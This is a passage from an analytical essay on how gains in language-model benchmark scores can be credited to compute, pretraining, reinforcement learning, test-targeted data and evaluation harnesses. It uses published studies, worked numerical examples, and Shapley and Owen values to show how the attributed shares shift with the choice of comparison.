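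The length of training also affects the comparison. Khatri and colleagues found that a large mixture-of-experts model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning. After a short run, the gap between two base models mostly reflects how fast each one learns, while after a long run it mostly reflects the best performance each can reach. These two models also differed in architecture, so the result cannot be credited to size alone.

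The pattern reverses on saturated benchmarks because accuracy has a maximum. Shen and colleagues found that the improvement from reinforcement learning slowed on easy puzzles as the stronger models approached full marks. Gains from any other cause would show a similar ceiling effect.

The evidence is mixed for base models that have already learned to reason. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models which had already been through reinforcement learning gained very little from another round with almost any reward. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, however, the added mathematical text increased the gain. Zhang and colleagues cite another team's work in which Llama models trained further on reasoning data responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models. Reasoning data seem to increase the later gain when they teach skills that reinforcement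 learning can build on, and to reduce it when they have already taught what reinforcement learning would have taught.

### Improvement under random rewards

Shao and colleagues also trained models with rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were correct. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
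|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of the model's own answers | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A random draw, with a 50% chance | 21.4 points |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

Random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct ones. This gain depended on both the base model and the training. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, but the gain still required training, and most other base models did not show it. The Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested usually stayed level or got worse under random and wrong rewards.

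They suggest that the training brought out the Qwen model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning without running it. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. If the two success rates had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points, and a complete switch to code would have added 11.5. The habit can therefore explain the full gain of 21.4 points only if the model also became better at using code.

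Researchers disagree about how random rewards could strengthen any habit. GRPO limits, or clips, how far one update can change the model, and Shao and colleagues argue that this limit favours behaviour the model already prefers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) instead point to the model's strength, because a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

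Others suspect that the test problems were in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Shao and colleagues also tested models on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data were collected. There, rewards for something other than the correct answer changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

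Contamination is probably not the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They also trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When they came from the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Since both checkpoints learned from the same attempts and rewards, the difference between their gains must come from the checkpoints.

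These gains were erratic, however. Across twelve later checkpoints of OLMo-2, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. At the best checkpoint, four of the eight runs produced most of the gain.

Some of the reported gains may also come from testing the base model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues. In most of them, the base model scored well below its official or independently measured results, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly tested base model. Wrong prompts, poor sampling settings or a misread answer format can all lower the base model's score. Reinforcement learning then gets credit for teaching the model the test's format, which a few examples in the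 prompt might have done without any training.

### One attempt or many

Even with careful testing, whether reinforcement learning appears to help can depend on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than their base models at pass@1, but lower when k was large. They concluded that this training makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, but does not extend what it can do.

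Suppose a base model has a 25% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems out of 100, and no chance of solving the others. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 60 problems and none on the remaining 40. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, training raises the expected score from 20% to 54% with one attempt per problem, but lowers it from 80% to 60% with 128. The base model overtakes the trained model at five attempts. The measured contribution of reinforcement learning for the same two models is therefore 34 points with one attempt and −20 points with 128.

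Zhang and colleagues argue that studies disagree because they test different kinds of problem. They pretrained their models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on these problems improved pass@1 but not pass@128, because the base model could already solve nearly all of them given enough attempts. But when they applied reinforcement learning to slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42 points. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the improvement. It is less clear how far this applies to commercial models, because outsiders rarely know which skills their pretraining covered.

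Bansal and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning depended on whether they had fine-tuned the base model first. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When they first fine-tuned it on one worked solution per problem, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 further but lowered pass@32. They suggest that the fine-tuning had narrowed the range of solutions the model would try. But 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the original base model would catch up if given more.

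Shen and colleagues saw gains and losses in the same models. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes moved a correct move that the model had given a probability below 5% into its top three choices, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. For all but the smallest model, pass@16 hardly changed, and using the compute for more pretraining instead often improved it more.

Longer training may also matter. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The model found solution strategies that its base model lacked and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues trained for more than three times as many steps, but they measured the average success of single attempts, so their results do not show whether the longer training extended what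 the model could do.

A programmer with automatic tests can generate a hundred solutions and keep one that passes, so pass@100 is relevant. Someone asking for medical advice has no such test and needs the first answer to be right. A large k can also inflate the pass@k score of a base model that guesses. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12% of the time.

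### Longer outputs

A comparison that gives each model one attempt can still be uneven, because reasoning models often write much longer answers than their base models. When Khatri and colleagues raised the length limit during reinforcement learning from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but reached a higher final score.

Suppose a base model scores 40% with short answers and 44% when its developer makes it write long ones. After reinforcement learning, it scores 50% with short answers and 70% with long ones. The total gain is 30 points. Reinforcement learning accounts for 10 of them (33%) if we count it before the extra length, and 26 (87%) if we count it after. The extra length helps mainly because training taught the model to use it.

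Developers pay for training once, but they pay for longer answers every time someone uses the model. One answer of 8,000 tokens costs roughly as much as 16 answers of 500 tokens from the base model, so a fairer comparison might let the base model answer 16 times and submit its most common answer. Anyone who expresses the gain from reasoning as an equivalent amount of training compute also has to decide how to treat the extra cost of longer answers.

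### The boundary between base and post-training

Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. If the second is the later checkpoint, as their other results suggest, the extra pretraining alone added nothing, reinforcement learning alone added 5 points, and the two together added 51.5. The interaction is

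55 − 8.5 − 3.5 + 3.5 = 46.5 points,

or 90% of the joint gain. Pretraining gets either no credit or 90% of it, depending on whether we count it before or after reinforcement learning.

The two checkpoints had equal scores before reinforcement learning, and any order-preserving change of scale would leave them equal. But both scores are near the floor, and a finer test might have found a difference. Pretraining would then get some credit of its own, though most of the gain in accuracy would still require both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The earlier checkpoint lacked something that reinforcement learning needed, and the later one did not use it until after that training. Neither fact justifies crediting the 46.5 points to one stage alone.

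Dividing the gain between the base model and post-training also requires knowing where the base model ends. Many developers now add mid-training, a stage between broad pretraining and post-training that uses selected text or worked problems. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, mid-training used next-token prediction, as pretraining does, but on problems from the same range as those used in reinforcement learning. For the same compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

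A little mid-training can considerably change how much a base model gains from post-training. After 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-2 gained 4.3 points on average from training with random rewards. After the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, it gained 26.8. Those tokens were about 0.1% of its training text, but which stage gets credit for the difference depends on whether we count them as part of the base.

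Pretraining and post-training overlap in both method and data. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a form of mid-training that includes reinforcement learning on pretraining text. Other developers move reasoning examples into pretraining. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) notes that an earlier study of instruction data in pretraining did not check whether the data's small advantage survived later post-training on reasoning. If post-training would have supplied the same skill, moving the examples earlier changes which stage gets the credit but not the final model.

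Moving the boundary between the base model and post-training can also hide an interaction. Suppose a pretrained model scores 20%, mid-training alone raises it to 30%, reinforcement learning alone to 25%, and both together to 60%. Post-training adds 30 of the 40 points gained if mid-training counts as part of the base model, and all 40 if it counts as post-training. In the second case, the 25-point interaction between the two stages falls entirely within post-training and no longer appears as an interaction. Two developers could therefore train identical models in identical ways and still report different shares for post-training.

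## How the benchmark and the level of capability change the shares

Researchers comparing finished products are limited to what developers have released, so they can't choose what varies as they could if they post-trained several base models in the same way. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Depending on the comparison, compute's share of the credit is a third, more than 100%, or negative.

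They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing. They left out reasoning models because their data do not cover the compute such models use while answering. Their regression has the form

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model,

where C is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The last three terms divide up what compute leaves unexplained, and the period term represents progress that spread across the field.

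A gain of 0.79 in log-odds is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. Models from the last period score 0.69 higher in log-odds than comparable models from the first, so shared progress was equivalent to using about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)).

### The best models and the smallest adequate ones

Mertens and colleagues apply this regression to two pairs of models. The frontier pair is Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models of the first and last periods. The models in the fixed-level pair both come from major developers and scored at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 is an early model that met these criteria, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest later one.

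| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Change in log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change in log-odds | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Because of rounding, the parts do not add up exactly. At the frontier, compute accounts for about 115% of the gain. GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute, release date and developer would predict, while Llama 2 70B scored higher, so the model term subtracts about half of the gain. If the regression is right, Llama 2 70B would have scored about 89% with GPT-4.5's compute and no other change, more than GPT-4.5 scored.

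For the fixed-level pair, compute's share of the gain would be −1.4 divided by 0.1, or −1,400%, which is useless because the score hardly changed. It makes more sense to ask what allowed a model with a fiftieth of the compute to do as well. Shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5 and the difference between developers a factor of about 10, so each gets roughly half the credit.

Which of the two comparisons is more useful depends on the question. An investor who wants to know why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023 should look at the frontier pair, where the main change was a 5,000-fold increase in compute. A regulator worried about how cheaply someone could reproduce an existing ability should look at the fixed-level pair, where better methods made up for a large cut in compute.

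How the pairs of models are chosen largely determines whether compute's contribution is positive or negative. Record-breaking models tend to use a lot of compute, while the smallest model known to reach a given score can only be replaced by a smaller one. When Mertens and colleagues also counted small developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 8,000-fold instead of 50-fold.

Minitron 4B has the same accounting problem as DistilBERT. Nvidia made it by pruning a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure apparently leaves out the larger model's training.

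### Shares of variance, level and gain

Compute's share also depends on what we divide.

| What is divided | Compute's share |
|---|---|
| Variance in scores across all 809 models | 32% |
| The score of Llama 2 70B | 77% |
| The score of GPT-4.5 | 88% |
| The gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | about 115% |

Compute's share of the variance is low partly because many models in the sample are versions of one another. About 770 of them build on 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues generally assign each version the training compute of its base, so compute can't explain differences between versions with the same base. Post-training probably causes many of these differences, but the regression has no separate term for it, so its effects end up in the developer and model terms.

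Compute's share also depends on how widely compute varies among the models being compared. A model at the 95th percentile of the sample used about 1,300 times as much compute as one at the 5th, while the two frontier models differ by a factor of 5,000. Compute can therefore account for most of the difference between those two models but only a third of the variation across the sample.

The shares of 77% and 88% refer to the level of each model's score, which requires a zero point. Log-odds have no natural one, since a log-odds of 0 just means a score of 50%. Mertens and colleagues do not state which zero point they used, but their published coefficients reproduce both shares if compute counts from about 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that budget, the regression predicts a score of about 0.1%. Other starting points give different shares:

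| Compute counted from | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 83% | 91% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 77% | 88% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 62% | 84% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 34% | 78% |

A share of a final temperature also depends on where the scale puts zero. A heater that warms a room from 15 °C to 20 °C accounts for a quarter of the final temperature in Celsius but 13% in Fahrenheit, where the room goes from 59 to 68 degrees. If the heater and the sun warm the room together, however, the heater's share of the rise is the same in both units. Similarly, shares of a gain in log-odds do not depend on the point from which compute is measured.

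The study's best-known result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, seems to come from these shares of a level. But the abstract describes it as a share of performance differences, and MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary from the researchers' institution, attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to scale alone. Readers could easily mistake this figure for compute's share of the improvement from one frontier model to the next, which is above 100% in the same regression.

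### Estimated compute and uneven slopes

The frontier comparison depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. For 16 models, including large proprietary ones, Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose estimates they consider very uncertain. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, compute would contribute 2.1 to the log-odds (84% of the gain) instead of 2.9, and the model term would rise from −1.3 to about −0.5. Some of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency may therefore come from an error in the compute estimate.

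Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these 16 models, which made DeepSeek V3 the best model of the last period. Compute was still the largest contributor, at +1.5, but its share of the gain is unclear. The listed contributions add up to +1.2, the two models' scores imply a gain of 1.8, and the table gives a total of 2.5. Compute's share would be 125%, 82% or 60%, depending on which total is right.

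The slope of 0.79 is also an average. Among the major developers' models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. Applying the larger models' regression to the frontier pair lowers compute's share of the gain from 115% to 68%. Errors in the estimated compute of proprietary models could explain part of the shallower slope, since random errors in measuring a cause usually make its effect look weaker. Compute may also bring smaller improvements in log-odds at higher levels.

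These separate regressions also complicate the claim that technical progress matters most below the frontier. The main regression can't test that claim, because it assumes that shared progress is equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute at every level. The separate regressions imply a factor of about 1.7 for the smaller models and 51 for the larger ones, which suggests the opposite. But each relies on only 61 models, and the estimate for the smaller ones is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The factor of 51 is also large partly because scores rise slowly with compute among the larger models, so matching a given gain in score takes more compute.

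Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference was not statistically significant. With standard errors this large, the test can't rule out a moderate change, so it provides little evidence that the gains from better methods are the same at every scale. The results also may not apply to reasoning models. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest contributor.

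### A mathematics benchmark

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH collection, using 785 models.

| | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute equivalent of shared progress | 7.5× | 11× |
| Spread in efficiency between individual models | 41× | 186× |
| Compute's share of the score level, early and late frontier model | 77% and 88% | 75% and 73% |

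The spread compares models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency after allowing for developer and release period. On MMLU-Pro, a 41-fold increase in compute raises a score by about 1.3 in log-odds, enough to take it from 50% to 78%. On mathematics, models with the same compute, developer and release period differ even more. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics specifically. The scores are slightly less comparable, however, because some models saw four worked examples before each question and others saw none.

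*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) supports this contrast using a different method. It estimates the score that the best post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute, rather than the average score. For most tasks, this upper limit follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, and the curve has stayed stable over time. For mathematical reasoning, the limit has kept rising, so newer models have done better with the same compute. A forecaster who used only mathematics benchmarks would therefore attribute a larger share of the gains to algorithms than one who used the other tasks.

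### Knowledge, code and the make-up of scale

Even when scale is the only cause of a gain, the best balance between parameters and training text depends on the task. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, they looked for the split between parameters and training text that gave the lowest loss on the answers to test questions. Compared with the best split for general text, the best split for factual questions had more parameters, and the best split for programming tasks had more training text. They first found this pattern in one group of datasets, then confirmed it in a second group that they had set aside.

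The training mixture could have caused this, because 58% of it was rich in factual knowledge and only 20% was code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the proportions at their smallest budget. As the share of code grew, the best split for programming moved toward more parameters. But when they compared knowledge and code at equal proportions of relevant text, knowledge still needed more parameters. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. For example, knowing one country's capital does not help predict another's, while the same programming rule applies in many programs.

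Measuring scale only in FLOP hides differences in parameter count and number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and one with 5 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens both take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the larger model answers more factual questions and the smaller one writes better programs, an analyst who records only training compute will find no difference in scale. Both advantages will then seem to come from better data or a better recipe.

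The experiments with different mixtures used only the smallest budget, and code was the only kind of reasoning tested. The split between parameters and text may also matter less in larger models, where the loss changes more gradually as parameters replace text. The results are good evidence that tasks differ in how much they benefit from parameters and from text, but they do not show how large the difference is in frontier models.

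The same mix of training data can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, 2025) predicted the scores of existing models from their design. Adding features such as the composition of the training data improved the predictions by 3–28% over using only parameters and tokens. Models whose training data were about 15–25% code balanced performance on language and programming tasks. Adding more code than that may raise programming scores but lower language scores, so the same change in data would get a positive share on one test and a negative share on the other.

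### Training for the test task

Developers can also choose data with a particular benchmark in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that finds pretraining documents resembling benchmark examples by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their content. This prepares the model for that kind of test without putting the test questions in the training data.

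Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much such preparation can matter. They compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. At the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This reduced the difference to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

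Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could also create or remove the newer models' lead by changing the format of the questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer and older models did about equally well under this method. When the researchers instead listed the options and had the models pick one, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. MMLU usually lists the options, and switching it to likelihood scoring reduced the newer models' lead from 7 points to about 1. The newer models had apparently improved at answering multiple-choice questions much more than at the subjects being tested.

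The cause that gets credit for the 19-point lead on GSM8K again depends on the order in which we count the causes. If we count newer pretraining before fine-tuning, it gets all 19 points, but if we count it afterwards, it gets almost nothing. The two are substitutes, since either can teach what the benchmark requires. The newer models' advantage can still be real, because training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can teach skills as well as a format, and people who use a model without fine-tuning it benefit from the skills it already has.

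Fine-tuning also changes how much compute appears to contribute. Without it, the Pythia research models scored no better than chance at any size, so extra compute seemed to make no difference. After fine-tuning, their scores rose with compute along nearly the same line as those of the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families. Among the older models, the compute at which MMLU scores began to rise fell from 1.3 × 10²² to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP after training on 64,000 examples. Replacing accuracy with a continuous score did not remove the sudden rise on MMLU, which is further evidence that strict scoring can't explain every jump.

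Mertens and colleagues infer shared progress from release dates, so their estimate would include any growing tendency to train for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this problem extended to both benchmarks in that study, MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. Part of the 7.5-fold and 11-fold progress may therefore come from better preparation for these tests, which the regression can't separate from improvements that would also help with other tasks.

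Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, later applied the same idea to post-training. They wanted to prepare models without a separate training set, because the choice of training set alone could change a model's accuracy on MATH-500 by more than 16 points. They first used reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer, then continued on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, rewarding the model when an attempt matched its most common answer.

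Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several versions that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. Those versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average. After every model received the same preparation, the difference almost disappeared. To check that the models had not merely adapted to particular questions, Wang and Heckel prepared them on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, with nearly the same results.

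This shows that a small amount of reinforcement learning could replace most of what the longer training had added on these tests. It does not show that reinforcement learning is worthless, because the prepared base model had also been through it. The experiments with random rewards showed that the Qwen2.5-Math models also respond unusually well to almost any reward, although Wang and Heckel report a similar pattern for some Llama models. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage after the preparation, so imitating a strong teacher seems to have given them something that the other models could not quickly learn.

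### The software around the model

Some gains come not from compute, data, architecture or post-training but from the harness, the software that gives a model its task, passes on its actions and controls what information it keeps between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the model has to work out the rules and goals by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best score of OpenAI's newest model was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

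ARC Prize's Standard harness works in the same way for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories so that the model can continue working from them. ARC Prize tested both at several settings for how much the model reasons:

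| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from no reasoning effort to the maximum adds 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter. Changing both the harness and the effort raises the score from 35.2% to 98.6%. The harness accounts for 97% of that gain if we change it first and 57% if we change it second. In log-odds, those shares are 82% and 77%, so most of the apparent interaction comes from the lack of room near 100%. The score also reflects how few actions the model needs, so it is not strictly a success rate, but the log-odds rescaling still applies.

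The row for low effort is harder to explain this way. Going from no effort to low effort reduced the score by 17.7 points with the Standard harness but raised it by 1.3 points with the Provider Adapter. If the 1.3-point rise is more than noise, this is a crossover, so rescaling can't remove it.

A comparison between models can easily credit the model with gains that came from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's score of 99.9% spread widely alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. Changing the harness therefore accounted for 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain.

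The harness's share would be different if we counted its contribution first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its scores. If these settings also tripled the score of 7.8%, Sol would have reached about 23%, and the harness would account for only 16 of the 92 points. Changing the harness does not alter a model's parameters, but how much the change helps may depend on earlier training, because the model has to be able to use the information it keeps.

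### What a composite index averages away

Composite indices, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, combine many benchmarks into one number. This reduces the influence of any single test, but a factor's share of the combined gain may not match its share of the gain on any individual test. In the following invented example, a developer adds parameters and training text, and their effects simply add up.

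| | Factual questions | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from more parameters | 12 points | 2 points | 7 points |
| Gain from more text | 4 points | 10 points | 7 points |
| Share of parameters | 75% | 17% | 50% |

The average gives parameters and text equal shares, though they don't matter equally on either benchmark. If the index included a second programming benchmark with the same results, the share of parameters would fall to 40%, even though the models were the same. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If more code in the training data raises programming scores by 8 points and lowers language scores by 8, that change gets a share of zero.

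A measure that looks broad may not balance the abilities it is meant to combine. Roberts and colleagues measured loss on three general collections of text, two of web pages and one of code. As they changed the proportions of knowledge and code in the training data, loss on the web pages closely followed performance on factual questions, loss on the code followed performance on programming, and none of the three reflected both abilities. At the smallest compute budget, choosing a different collection changed the estimated best number of parameters by more than 30%.

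A single benchmark score can also combine gains in different abilities. Someone who saw only the total score on MMLU might conclude that better data had taught newer models more facts, when the models had mainly become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

The mix of tests behind an index's gains can also change as models improve. Suppose an index averages an easy test of facts and a hard test of mathematics. Early models gain mostly on the facts test, where extra parameters help, until they approach 100%. Later models can raise the index mainly through mathematics, where post-training may help more. Post-training's share would rise even if its effect on each test stayed the same.

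## Dividing the gain with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides what a team earns among its members. For a capability gain, the members are the causes and the earnings are the improvement in the score. Each cause's share is the improvement it adds, averaged over all the orders in which the causes could have arrived.

Let v(S) be the score of a model in which the causes in the set S have their new values and the others keep their old ones. The credit of cause i is

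φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)],

where n is the number of causes and the sum runs over all n! orders. For each order, B is the set of causes that come before i, so the bracket contains what i adds on its arrival.

The four invented scores were 30 for the old model, 50 with more compute, 32 with post-training and 70 with both. Compute adds 20 points if it comes first and 38 if it comes second, an average of 29. Post-training adds 2 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 11. The two averages sum to the full 40-point gain.

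Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

1. The credits add up to the total gain.
2. If a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each cause's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits on those two.
3. A cause that never changes the score gets nothing.
4. Two causes get equal credit if swapping one for the other never changes the score.

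We can derive the 29 and 11 from these conditions. The gain consists of 20 points that appear whenever compute is new, 2 that appear whenever there is post-training, and 18 that appear only when both are present. Compute gets all 20 points of the first part because post-training never affects it, and post-training gets the 2 for the same reason. The two causes are interchangeable in the third part, since neither adds any of the 18 points without the other, so the fourth condition gives them 9 each. The second condition lets us add the parts, which gives compute 20 + 9 = 29 points and post-training 2 + 9 = 11.

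The fourth condition, symmetry, is therefore the only reason for splitting the interaction equally. The analyst adopts it before looking at any scores and cannot test it against them. Without it, any weighted average of the credits from the two orders satisfies the other three conditions, and compute's credit can be anything from 20 to 38 points. In Lewontin's example, the man who mixes the mortar and the man who lays the bricks would each get credit for half the wall, since there is no wall without both. That may be a fair way to pay them, but it doesn't show how much of the wall each man built.

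### The list of causes

Adding more small models to a sample would change the shares of variance that Mertens and colleagues report, but not a Shapley value calculated from these four scores. Splitting one cause into two can change that value. Suppose an analyst replaces compute with its two ingredients, parameters and training tokens. Without post-training, the score stays at 30 if only one of them grows and rises to 50 if both do. Post-training still adds 20 points if both have grown and 2 if not.

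There are now six possible orders. Post-training comes last in two of them and adds 20 points. In the other four, it comes before parameters, tokens or both, and adds 2. Its average falls from 11 points to 8, while parameters and tokens get 16 each, or 32 together. The models and their scores are unchanged, but the 18 points of interaction now require three causes instead of two, so each gets a third.

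If the analyst divided compute into five parts, all of them necessary, post-training would get only 5 points. If the analyst instead left compute whole and divided post-training into two necessary parts, post-training's total credit would rise to 14 points. In practice, parameters and tokens each have some value without the other, so the effect should be smaller. But studies do use different lists of causes. In one of the two main applications to AI progress, compute is a single cause, while in the other, parameters and tokens are separate causes.

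In *Who's responsible?*, Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021) share credit between a learning algorithm and its data by treating every training example as a separate cause. The algorithm's credit is its average advantage over a baseline algorithm on training sets of every size, from empty to full, with equal weight on each size. In one experiment, they compared classifiers that label a point by a vote among its k nearest examples. With all 300 examples, those with k = 1, 3 and 5 were equally accurate, but k = 1 got the most credit because it did better with fewer examples. If credit were divided this way, an architecture that needs a large corpus would get little, because half of the average comes from training sets less than half the full size.

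Yona and colleagues also had to decide whether the baseline should get credit. Suppose a dataset combined with either a baseline algorithm or an identical copy of it scores 80, and anything less scores 0. If both algorithms are eligible for credit, the data get 53.3 points and the algorithms 13.3 each, so the developer who copied the baseline gets as much credit as its inventor. They avoid this by treating the baseline as common knowledge that gets no credit, which reduces the copy's credit to zero.

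### Grouping causes in advance

One fix is to treat some causes as a group. The Owen value, which *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) traces to a 1977 paper by Owen, divides credit first among groups and then among the members of each group. It counts only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes the groups as joining "all or nothing".

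Grouping parameters with tokens excludes the two orders in which post-training is added between them. In the other four, post-training adds 2 points twice and 20 points twice, so its credit returns to 11. Another analyst might reasonably group tokens with post-training, because both consist largely of choosing text to train on.

| How the analyst lists the causes | Parameters | Tokens | Post-training |
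|---|---|---|---|
| Compute as a single cause | 29 (with tokens) | | 11 |
| Three separate causes | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Parameters and tokens grouped | 14.5 | 14.5 | 11 |
| Tokens and post-training grouped | 19 | 14.5 | 6.5 |

With the Owen value, an analyst can't change post-training's credit by dividing compute more finely, provided everyone agrees on the groups. Agreement is hardest for causes that fit more than one group, such as Chinchilla scaling.

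### Image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values to explain progress on ImageNet, a test in which programs identify the main object in a photograph. They fitted an equation to the published accuracy of models from different years:

accuracy = σ(C) · σ(D),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. C increases with the logarithm of training compute and with the calendar year, and D increases with the logarithm of the number of training images and with the year. The year stands in for better algorithms. To compare two models, they replaced the old model's year, compute and number of images with the new model's, in all six orders, and averaged the changes in predicted accuracy.

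| Models compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no increase |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
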